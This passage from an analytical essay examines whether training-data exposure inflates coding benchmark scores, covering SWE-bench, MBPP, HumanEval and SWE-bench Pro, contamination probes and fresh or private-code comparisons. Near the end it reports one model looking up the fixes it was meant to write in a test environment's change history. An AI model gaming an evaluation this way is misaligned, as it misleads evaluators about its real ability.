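Riddell and colleagues accounted for difficulty in a better way, by comparing models trained on different data. The Stack contained solutions to 104 of the 500 MBPP problems they used. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of those 104 and 33.8% of the others. If the 104 problems were simply easy, a model that had not seen the solutions should also do well on them. CodeGen-NL was trained on The Pile, which contained solutions to only two of the 104. It solved 11.5% of the 104 and 19.6% of all 500, so for CodeGen-NL the problems that StarCoderBase had seen were harder than average.

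This is good evidence that exposure raised StarCoderBase's score. If the seen and unseen problems were equally hard, exposure added (104/500) × (71.2 − 33.8), or about 8, of its 41.6 points. If the seen problems were harder for StarCoderBase too, exposure added more.

The same check does not work for HumanEval. StarCoderBase solved 64.5% of the problems it had seen and 22.6% of the rest, an even bigger gap. But of the 20 problems with solutions in The Pile, 16 also had solutions in The Stack, so there is no comparison model that had not seen them. These may be common, easy functions that appear in any large collection of code.

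Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the MBPP problems. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on that half and by two on the other. Difficulty cannot explain this gap, because they chose the half at random. The effect may differ in size in ordinary pre-training, where a solution might appear once among billions of files. Olmo 3's training data also already contained equivalents of all the problems, so the experiment measures the effect of extra exposure.

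Having similar code in the training data does not guarantee that a model will solve a problem, either. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. StarCoderBase got it wrong even though similar code appeared at least ten times in its training data. Riddell and colleagues suggest that code this simple is hard for a model to associate with any particular description.

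It is less clear whether exposure changes how models rank. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that the order changes between contaminated and uncontaminated benchmarks. When Riddell and colleagues removed every MBPP problem with a close match in the training data, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9, but the order of their three models stayed the same. StarCoderBase was too far ahead for the removal to change its rank. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were less than two points apart, but both were trained on The Pile and so were exposed to the same solutions. The stable order therefore gives little assurance to someone choosing between two closely matched models with different training data.

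## How can a closed chatbot be shown to have seen the answers?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their chatbots' training data, so outsiders cannot search it as Zhou and colleagues searched The Stack. Outsiders usually cannot calculate negative log-likelihood either, because the companies' services generally return only text. They can send a prompt and try to work out where the answer came from.

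One approach is to compare the model's patch with the human-written gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark built on open-source projects, did this for every successful attempt. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the Jaccard similarity between the lines the model added and the lines the human added was only about 0.1. *SWE Atlas* treats this as evidence, but not proof, that the models were not reproducing fixes from memory.

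Wu and colleagues argue that such comparisons can mislead in both directions. A model may write the same fix as the human without having seen it, because the issue makes the fix obvious. In one Flask task, the user asks for a `ValueError` when a name is empty, and the gold patch adds exactly that. A model may also have memorised the idea of a fix but write it differently, especially after a long session of edits and test runs. Researchers have therefore looked for answers that a model would be very unlikely to give unless it had seen the material.

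### Hiding the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten OpenAI and Anthropic models could name a file that needed changing when given only the name of a project and the text of an issue, with no code or list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched one of the files in the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for OpenAI's o3.

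A model can often guess file names without having seen the fix. For example, one issue reports that `RidgeClassifierCV`, part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, rejects an option. The user's sample code imports `linear_model`, and anyone who knows the library would start looking in the folder of that name. We therefore can't conclude much from the 76% until we know how well the same models do on issues whose fixes they are less likely to have seen.

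For comparison, Liang and colleagues sampled 200 SWE-bench tasks that are not in the Verified subset. They also collected 217 newer issues from the same projects, mostly from after SWE-bench was created, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, which the models had probably trained on as well.

| Tasks | Accuracy, lowest to highest model | Average of the ten models | Average without issues that mention a file path or import |
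|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 43–59% | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular projects | 46–56% | 50% | 37% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest accuracy on the other projects, but its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Accuracy was lower still on 75 tasks in C#, another programming language, and on 39 tasks from RefactorBench, a set of code-reorganisation exercises. Both sets are poor comparisons. RefactorBench instructions, for example, average 15 tokens, against 451 for a SWE-bench Verified issue, so the models had much less information.

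These models, then, score about 50 points on any popular Python project, which leaves 17 of the 67 points to explain. Explicit mentions of files do not explain this gap, because it grows to about 20 points when we drop the issues that contain a path or an import statement. Subtler clues, such as the name of a class, might still explain it.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual tasks and are biased towards the 12 SWE-bench projects. Their figures support the first conclusion much better than the second. A model biased towards those projects, which include Django but not NumPy, should do better on new Django issues than on NumPy issues, but the two averages are the same.

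Even the results behind the first conclusion have another possible explanation. Projects add and rename files, so a model that learned an old layout will miss some files in newer issues even if it never saw any fixes. If the issues from the other projects are recent too, the same explanation applies to them. The small gap between SWE-bench Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks is weaker evidence still. Developers had screened the Verified tasks for vague descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess, and one version of GPT-4o did better on the unscreened tasks.

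A second experiment tested memory of the code itself. The model had to write a missing function, given the issue, the function's name and the rest of the file. Liang and colleagues calculated what share of the five-token sequences in the model's function also occurred in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 29% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18% on newer issues and 14% on other projects. The differences were far smaller for some OpenAI models, such as GPT-4.1, which had an overlap of 8% on SWE-bench Verified and 6% on other projects.

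Since a model could also score well by remembering the faulty version, Liang and colleagues measured the overlap with that version too. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's code overlapped more with the repaired version than with the faulty one, by 6.2 percentage points. On newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the faulty version. This contrast is the best evidence in the paper, because a model that repaired these functions by skill should lean towards the repaired version on new issues too.

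In the last experiment, the model saw only the code above the changed lines, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. But we cannot tell how many of the matches were good guesses, because a changed passage can be a single predictable line and Liang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on newer code.

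### Questioning the model

In February 2026, OpenAI tested for contamination more directly by having GPT-5 question three chatbots (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each one. It could rewrite the instructions, give hints, or supply the first words of an answer for the chatbot to continue. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the chatbot had produced and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".

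The most convincing result is the Django fix that Gemini 3 Flash recalled when GPT-5 gave it only the identifier `django__django-11099`. The bug was in the rule for valid usernames. Django's pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end. The fix changed two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Gemini's response described the problem in nearly the original words, named the right file, and gave both changed lines with the correct line numbers. The identifier contains no clue about the bug, so Gemini could not have worked out this answer from it through programming skill.

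OpenAI's example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of exposure to the answers than it looks. GPT-5 mentioned an Astropy issue about stopping an automatic conversion of data and asked for the relevant code. Claude named the file and the method, and quoted a comment and the four lines below it word for word. OpenAI presents this as recall of the change that fixed the issue. However, the quoted lines were in Astropy before the fix, and the human patch deleted them, so a model could have learned them from an old copy of the library without seeing the fix or the benchmark. Claude also said that the fix stopped the conversion, but this was already in the question.

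Such leading questions are a serious worry because GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. A prober that has the answer can recognise a partly correct reply and press for more, but it can also reveal the answer in its questions. For every case graded as strong, OpenAI had another model check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the transcripts it published. That is a reasonable safeguard for the published examples, but the other strong cases were checked only by a model.

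The probe is good at detecting recall but poor at measuring how common it is. GPT-5 was searching for the worst case, with 15 attempts on each of 500 tasks, and OpenAI does not say how many tasks it graded as strong. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with human questioners, in which every model recalled details of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of tasks. The probe also does not rank the companies. OpenAI excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and accepts that the three models it chose probably differ in ability.

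The company also ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and found fewer and milder cases. No chatbot produced a complete gold patch. This shows that GPT-5 could not extract a "memory" from every task, but some of the difference may come from length, since a long patch is harder to recite in full than a two-line one. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because of these results. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, a problem unrelated to exposure.

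*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes a method that needs no hints. The model solves the same task several times in separate sessions, and the researcher measures how much the solutions differ. The solutions should vary less if the model is reciting a memorised answer, but they should also vary less if the task is a one-line bug with an obvious repair. Low variation is therefore hard to interpret on the tasks that are easiest to memorise.

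### Tracing the project and its fix

Wu and colleagues' tool, BenchChecker, first tests whether the model trained on the project and then checks whether the fix was in the project's code at the time. It does not try to extract the fix from the model.

The first test relies on snippets that are common inside one project and rare elsewhere. Suppose `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` often appear together in a project. The software gives the model the code up to the point where `enableTypeCheck` should come, collects many continuations, and counts a hit if the exact word is among them. A hit means little if the word is common in other projects or if the preceding code gives it away, so the software prioritizes words that are rare elsewhere and hard to predict from the context.

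Some hits will still be luck. Let P₀ be the chance of a hit in a project that the model has never seen. If the software tries n snippets and gets k hits, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is:

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets out of n. Suppose the model scores 6 hits on 20 snippets and P₀ is 0.1. Luck alone would give two hits on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time, so the model has probably seen the project. But this conclusion depends heavily on P₀. If P₀ were 0.2, luck would give six or more hits about 20% of the time, and the same result would not show that the model had seen the project. Wu and colleagues found that values of about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java worked best. The Java value is higher because Java code is more repetitive. The formula also assumes that the snippets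 are independent, which is only roughly true of code from a single project. The software removes near-duplicates to limit this problem, and it gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

The second stage checks whether the fix was in the project's code at the training cutoff, without using the model. Developers who gather code usually take a recent copy of each project, so a fix that was still there at the cutoff was probably in the training data. The software strips comments from the gold patch, looks for matching code in the project as it stood at the cutoff, and counts the fix as present if every part has a close match. If the match is unclear, it puts the code from the cutoff into the old faulty version and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the project contained an equivalent fix at the cutoff.

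Wu and colleagues checked the method on three open models, treating the second version of The Stack as their known training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated task gets a higher contamination score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. For StarCoder2, BenchChecker reached 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.85 on Defects4J. Older methods based on token probabilities stayed near 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, much as Zhou and colleagues found with perplexity.

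This check contains a mistake. The second version of The Stack runs to September 2023, but the other two models, StarCoder and CodeGen2, came out in May of that year and cannot have trained on it. The labels for those two models are therefore unreliable, though probably only slightly, because most of the fixes were made before May 2023.

### What happens when the exposed tasks are removed

Wu and colleagues then applied BenchChecker to the public SWE-bench Verified rankings from October 2025. The project test was positive for every closed model on every project. This is unsurprising for libraries as popular as Django, but it means the test did not distinguish between tasks. Whether a task counted as contaminated therefore depended only on the project's history and the model's cutoff date. Where the company had not published a cutoff, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the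 model's release.

Wu and colleagues counted between 128 and 174 of the 500 tasks as clean, depending on the model, and compared the resolved rate on those tasks with the rate on the whole benchmark. For tasks that human developers expected to take one to four hours, which the paper calls medium difficulty, the resolved rate of each of the ten leading entries fell by more than 20% of its original value.

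The samples behind this result are tiny. One entry based on Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 14 of all 42 such tasks (33%) and 6 of the 25 clean ones (24%). Two more successes on the clean tasks would have nearly closed the gap. The ten entries are also not independent, since seven of them used Claude 4 models on the same tasks. On the much larger sample of 261 tasks rated at 15 to 60 minutes, none of the ten entries fell by more than 3.4% of its original rate, and two improved slightly.

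Across the whole benchmark, the effect seems smaller for newer models. Wu and colleagues report that the resolved rate fell by 42.5% of its original value for GPT-4, released in 2023, and by only 5.2% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, released in 2025. They conclude that newer models generalise better. The table uses their counts for the best entry with each model.

| Model | Released | All tasks | "Clean" tasks | Relative fall | Fall in points | Fall in points, same mix of difficulty |
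|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | 15.8% | 9.4% | 40.7% | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 15.6 | 13.4 |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 6.7 | 2.9 |
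| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Much of the apparent trend comes from expressing the fall as a share of the original score. GPT-4 fell 9.5 points from 22.4% and GPT-5 fell 7.4 points from 71.8%, so falls of similar size become very different shares. In percentage points, the fall ranges from 6 to 16 for 2024 models and from 4 to 9 for 2025 models, which is still a decline but a much less steep one than the relative decline from 42.5% to 5.2%.

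The clean tasks are also harder. One-to-four-hour tasks make up 14% of Claude 4's clean set but 8% of the full benchmark. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving each level of difficulty the same weight as in the full benchmark. This reduces Claude 4's fall from 6.7 points to 2.9. With 174 tasks, chance could easily produce a larger fall than that.

Difficulty ratings probably do not capture every difference between the clean tasks and the rest. BenchChecker usually labels a task "clean" because somebody later removed or rewrote the fix. Every part of a patch must survive for the fix to count as present, so large patches that touch several files are more likely to end up in the clean group. Such patches are also hard for models. Of the 25 clean tasks that the leading entries consistently failed, 15 needed changes in more than one file. This bias would make the models' scores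 look more inflated than they are.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. A later cutoff should mean more exposure, yet Claude 4's clean set has 174 tasks and GPT-4's has 132, because the projects had rewritten more of the fixes by Claude 4's cutoff. Those fixes had been public for years, and a company may well have kept older copies of the projects or trained on their full change history. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it small, because only 3.2% of the SWE-bench Verified fixes were in the second version of The Stack after disappearing from the project's current code. That figure describes a single public collection, and a company that has gathered code for many years may hold far more old versions. If so, the clean sets of newer models contain more and more tasks that the models have seen, and the measured effect would shrink even if the real inflation stayed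 the same.

### Is inflation growing or shrinking?

OpenAI holds nearly the opposite view of the trend. When it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it wrote that improvements "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". Its evidence includes the recalled patches and the nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. OpenAI did not run its probe on a series of older and newer models, so this evidence does not measure a trend.

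The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The rankings that Wu and colleagues used end in October 2025, while OpenAI focuses mainly on the six months before February 2026, when the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. Wu and colleagues also estimate how much of a model's whole score depends on exposure, whereas OpenAI's claim is about the latest gains. Once a model can resolve most of the ordinary tasks, many of those that remain have defective tests or descriptions. OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks and found such defects in 59.4% of them. A model may be able to pass a defective task only by remembering the original fix. Exposure could therefore explain a growing share of the latest gains even as its share of the whole score shrinks.

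Memorisation can also increase while score inflation falls. Better models would resolve more of the exposed tasks without remembering the answers, which leaves fewer tasks where memorisation could raise their scores.

Some models seem to remember more than others. When Liang and colleagues showed models only the code above the change, the rate of exact matches rose from 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Claude 4 Opus, though a better model also guesses better. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence. It had 13 models write whole programs from descriptions, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. Each description was based on a public project, so the study could measure the share of 12-token sequences in the model's code that also appeared in the original. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share never exceeded 34% on any of the 186 tasks. For the later Claude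 Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, it exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each, and the highest share was about 98%. Eight of the 13 models, including all those from OpenAI and Google, never exceeded 50%.

The copying did not clearly help. The three Claude models scored between 0.6 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the tasks with heavy overlap than on the other tasks. With so few tasks in that group, a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The result may not carry over to SWE-bench. Ding and colleagues wrote new descriptions and tests for every task, so a recited program could fail to meet them, whereas SWE-bench takes its tests from the same pull request as the fix.

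Anthropic has tested the disputed point more directly, by checking whether a newer model's lead disappears without the tasks it may have memorised. For the *System Card* (2026) of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, ignoring any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic then removed every task that this model flagged for any of the chatbots compared. At the main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks on three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points and remained large.

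Anthropic had an obvious interest in this outcome, and a screen of the patches will miss a fix that the model remembered and reworded. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that gains on these benchmarks now come mostly from exposure to the answers. For that to be true, the screen would have to miss most of the memorised fixes, and the missed ones would have to favour the newer model. OpenAI's claim is more plausible for models a point or two apart near the top of SWE-bench Verified, where a few remembered fixes could decide the ranking.

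## Do scores fall on code the model cannot have seen?

A researcher can also test a chatbot on code that was not in its training data and see whether the score falls. Such code is mainly either changes that programmers made after the model's training cutoff or private code that its owner never published. But new tasks may also be harder than old ones, which would lower the score even if having seen the old code had never helped.

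In a comparison by Siddiq and colleagues, model-written tests covered more than 69% of the branches in HumanEval and 2% of those in SF110. (A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as either side of an `if`.) But the two sets of code also differ in how hard they are to test, which weakens the comparison. A HumanEval function typically takes a number, a list or a string and returns a result, so one line of test code can call it and reach several branches. A class from one of SF110's SourceForge programs may need a database connection or several other objects before a test can call it. If the model gets one name wrong, the test won't compile and covers nothing.

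If only one SF110 test file in 20 compiled, and the ones that compiled covered 40% of the branches, overall coverage would be 0.05 × 40% = 2%, even though the working tests were decent. The size and complexity of the programs could therefore explain most of the gap. SF110's programs were also on a public website long before anyone trained these models, so they aren't unseen code.

### Tasks created after the cutoff

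Jimenez and colleagues made an early comparison of scores by task date when they released SWE-bench. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones, and most other models also showed little difference. But the scores were so low that, if a quarter of Claude 2's successes on the older tasks had depended on exposure, it would have scored only about one point lower on the later tasks than on the older ones.

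*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects new contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so that anyone can score a model on only the problems published after the model's training cutoff. A code model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did markedly worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, around the time of its release. A sudden fall at that point is stronger evidence that the model had seen the older problems than a low average on new problems would be, because contest problems are unlikely to become harder just when one company stops collecting data.

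Fresh tasks from whole projects are much harder to collect than contest problems, which are short and come with their own tests. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), at the cloud company Nebius, automated this work in *SWE-rebench*. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects, and filters much like those of SWE-bench left about 153,400. Getting each project to run is usually the slow part, because each needs its own supporting software. They had a language model read the project's files, write installation instructions and correct them after errors. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Their software then ran the tests with and without the human fix and kept 21,336 tasks.

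The team publishes a ranking based on the newest tasks. It runs every model itself, five times per task, with the same simple harness, and flags a result if any task is older than the model's release.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Microsoft, SWE-bench-Live. It began with 1,319 tasks created since the start of 2024, drawn from 93 projects. In September 2025, Microsoft decided to add 50 new Python tasks a month.

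### How far the scores fell

In 2025, Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on both SWE-bench Verified and fresh tasks from March and April of that year. All seven did worse on the fresh tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3% and Llama 3.3 70B from 18.1% to 11.2%, while Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 11.3% to 9.3%. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores.

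The models of early 2026 also scored lower on fresh tasks. The February ranking from SWE-rebench (2026) uses 57 tasks from 46 projects. The table compares its results with the scores that companies reported for SWE-bench Verified, as collected by the software company Morph (2026) and the benchmark tracker Steel.dev (2026).

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Fall in points |
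|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 65.3% | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 64.4% | 15.6 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8% | 62.8% | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 62.3% | 18.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 54.6% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% | 52.5% | 25.5 |

These falls are much larger than the inflation that Wu and colleagues' rescoring suggested for 2025 models, so they may have other causes. One could be the harness, since the companies chose their own for SWE-bench Verified, while the SWE-rebench team used the same one for every model.

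The rules of a benchmark can matter just as much. In February 2026, the SWE-rebench team stopped giving models a demonstration to follow and removed an 80-step limit. For some tasks, it also began telling models the names of the functions that the tests call. Kimi K2.5 resolved 37.9% of the January tasks and 58.5% of the February ones. AI-Radar (2026), a news site, gives January scores of 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.1% for GLM-5, so those two rose by about 14 and 21 points. The models stayed the same, but the tasks changed along with the rules, so how much each contributed is unknown. Together they moved scores about as much as the supposed effect of freshness.

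The table contains one hint that harder tasks and stricter rules do not fully explain the lower scores. GPT-5.2 and MiniMax M2.5 were level on SWE-bench Verified but ten points apart on the 57 fresh tasks, which both attempted under the same rules. Exposure to SWE-bench Verified, or a harness that suits it, may have raised MiniMax M2.5's older score more than GPT-5.2's. But the ten-point gap amounts to fewer than six tasks, so it could also be due to chance.

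Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on the older benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

### What else changes with the date

Fresh tasks may be of lower quality. Badertdinov and colleagues had too many tasks to check by hand, so they trained a language model to imitate the developers who had screened SWE-bench Verified. On held-out examples, the model judged the clarity of the issue correctly 79% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have done equally well, since about 80% of the examples had it. The model judged the fairness of the tests correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. Any unfair tasks that remain lower the score of every model, with or without prior exposure.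 Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that this can make scores lower than on benchmarks that people have checked.

Difficulty also varies from one batch to the next. GPT-4.1 resolved 31.1% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April. OpenAI gives its training cutoff as June 2024, so both batches should have been new to it, and prior exposure is unlikely to explain the drop. The published percentages are consistent with 117 tasks in the first batch and 105 in the second. With so few tasks, a drop of 4.4 points could easily be chance.

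Cutoffs are uncertain too. According to the public code page for Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, Claude 4.5's training data may include some of the answers because its cutoff was July 2025. The SWE-rebench team uses the release date instead, which is safer because a model can't be trained on code written after its release. But this leaves hardly any eligible tasks for the newest models.

A cutoff usually describes pre-training, and companies keep training their models afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour led to passing tests. Badertdinov and colleagues published their older tasks partly for this purpose, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) added 32,079 more in 20 programming languages. A model trained on these tasks has made thousands of attempts at tasks in the format that the SWE-rebench team uses to test it.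 Spiesberger and colleagues' results on other benchmarks suggest that such training might raise scores more than it raises skill. If it does, it will inflate scores on old and new tasks alike, so comparing scores by task date can't detect the effect.

New tasks usually come from old projects. For example, `sympy-28660`, one of the least frequently solved SWE-rebench tasks of November 2025, comes from SymPy, a mathematics library that is also one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. A model's training data can include much of SymPy's code without including the answer to this task, so its score on fresh tasks could still overstate how well it would do on a company's private code.

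Recent fixes are also online by the time a model is tested, so a model with web access might look them up. The SWE-rebench team turns off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked its runs by hand.

Writing new tasks avoids the problem that a fix may already be published. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes DeepSWE as a set of long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch for active open-source projects. A model trained before the human fix was written cannot have trained on that fix, though it has probably trained on other code from the same project.

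### How many new tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a model would resolve 70% of older tasks and 65% of equally hard new ones. To detect that difference reliably, a researcher needs this many tasks in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two resolved rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, at 5%. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂, at 80%. With rates of 0.70 and 0.65, the result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 tasks per group.

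No monthly set has close to 1,370 tasks. At 50 tasks a month, SWE-bench-Live would need more than two years to collect that many, and by then hardly anyone would still be using the model. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the SWE-rebench team has moved to larger batches, with 110 tasks for March to May 2026. The benchmark library Harbor lists 860 tasks across all the team's monthly sets. The table shows the smallest fall from 70% that a comparison with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would detect four times out of five.

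| Source of fresh tasks | Number of tasks | Smallest fall reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Live, one month | 50 | 21 points |
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 | 57 | 19 points |
| SWE-rebench, March to May 2026 | 110 | 14 points |
| SWE-rebench, all monthly sets | 860 | 7 points |

Running each task several times does little to make the score more precise. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks on all five attempts, six on some but not all attempts, and 17 on none. For the 51 tasks where every attempt had the same result, four of the five attempts added no information. The ranking gives the model's score as 65.3% with an error of 0.66 points, but that error covers only the variation between runs. Another 57 tasks of the same kind could easily have given a score six points higher or lower.

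A better comparison is already possible for older models. The SWE-rebench team has thousands of tasks from before 2025, so a researcher could compare a model's scores on 5,000 of them with its scores on the 860 newer ones. If the model's cutoff came before the first of the 860, this would detect a fall of about five points. Both groups of tasks would come from the same system, but the researcher would have to apply the same quality filters to each. The result would not show whether scores fall for a model released last month, which is usually the one people want to know about.

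### Code that was never public

Private code avoids the need for a date, because a model can't learn from a repository that its developer has never had. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, used this approach at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They divided 1,865 tasks from 41 projects into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Is the code public? | Are the tasks public? |
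|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | No | No |

The commercial part comes from start-ups that sold Scale access to their code. The projects in the other two parts have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which let anyone use the code but require anyone who distributes a program built from it to release that program on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reason that AI companies will keep such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble. The licences can at most deter companies, since the code is as easy to download as Django. OpenAI's probe found some contamination on SWE-bench Pro, so the licences probably didn't keep everything out.

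Models do much worse on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak evidence about the effect of exposure because the Pro tasks also require larger changes. Human solutions to Pro tasks average 107 changed lines across four files, while about a third of Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines. Comparing the public and commercial parts of SWE-bench Pro is fairer, because Scale selected and prepared both in the same way.

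Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that, at launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. GPT-5's score fell further, from 23.1% to 14.9%. With 276 commercial tasks, chance could explain the drop for Claude Opus 4.1 but is unlikely to explain the one for GPT-5.

Some later comparisons are misleading. Morph compares GPT-5's commercial score of 14.9% with a public score of 41.8%, a gap of 27 points, but GPT-5's public score at launch was 23.1%. Scale has run some models with a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, and others with 250 turns and no cap. The 27-point gap probably reflects a longer public run as much as the difference in code.

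Four newer models have scores on both the public and commercial parts from the same harness, mini-swe-agent. The public scores are Scale's, and Morph copied the commercial scores from Scale's second ranking in September 2026. The last column gives a 95% interval calculated from the published margins of error.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Fall in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 4 to 16 |
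| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 9 to 23 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 3 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | −2 to 12 |

Scores fall by about ten points on average on private code. Scale presents the commercial scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise, and they probably are for a company choosing a model for its own private code. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by seven points on the public part and trails it by almost four on the commercial part, although the commercial difference is within the margin of error.

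The cause of the drop is unclear. Start-up code may have fewer comments, odder conventions or a different mix of programming languages, any of which could make it harder even for a model that had seen neither part of the benchmark. GPT-5.4's score fell about 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6's, which suggests that something specific to the model also contributes, since we might expect harder code alone to lower all four models' scores by similar amounts. GPT-5.4 may have been exposed to the public projects, or it may be weaker in the languages that start-ups prefer. The two parts may also differ in their share of broken tasks, the defect that led OpenAI to stop recommending the benchmark.

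Some of the gap could also come from cheating during the test rather than from training, if models could look up fixes in the public part but not in the commercial part. According to Morph, a bug report from March 2026 found that the SWE-bench Pro test environments contained each project's full change history, including the fix that the model was supposed to write. Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, exploited this in 21% of a sample of 100 tasks. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not said which version of the harness produced its rankings.

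The held-out part could settle much of this. Its projects are public and have the same kind of licence as those in the public part, but nobody outside Scale has the tasks. If a model did well on the public part and poorly on the held-out part, the likely cause would be exposure to the public tasks or a harness tuned to them. If it did equally well on both but worse on the commercial part, the more likely cause would be that the start-ups' code is harder or that the model has never seen it. Scale built the held-out part to check for overfitting, but it doesn't plan to include the scores in its public rankings.

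### When private code gets into the training data

Private code can also end up in a model's training data, as happened with Grok 4.5. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI and released it in July 2026. Cursor also has its own benchmark, CursorBench. Epoch AI says the benchmark's tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor and often involve vague requests and changes to several files. Outsiders can't download the tasks, so CursorBench would seem safe from exposure.

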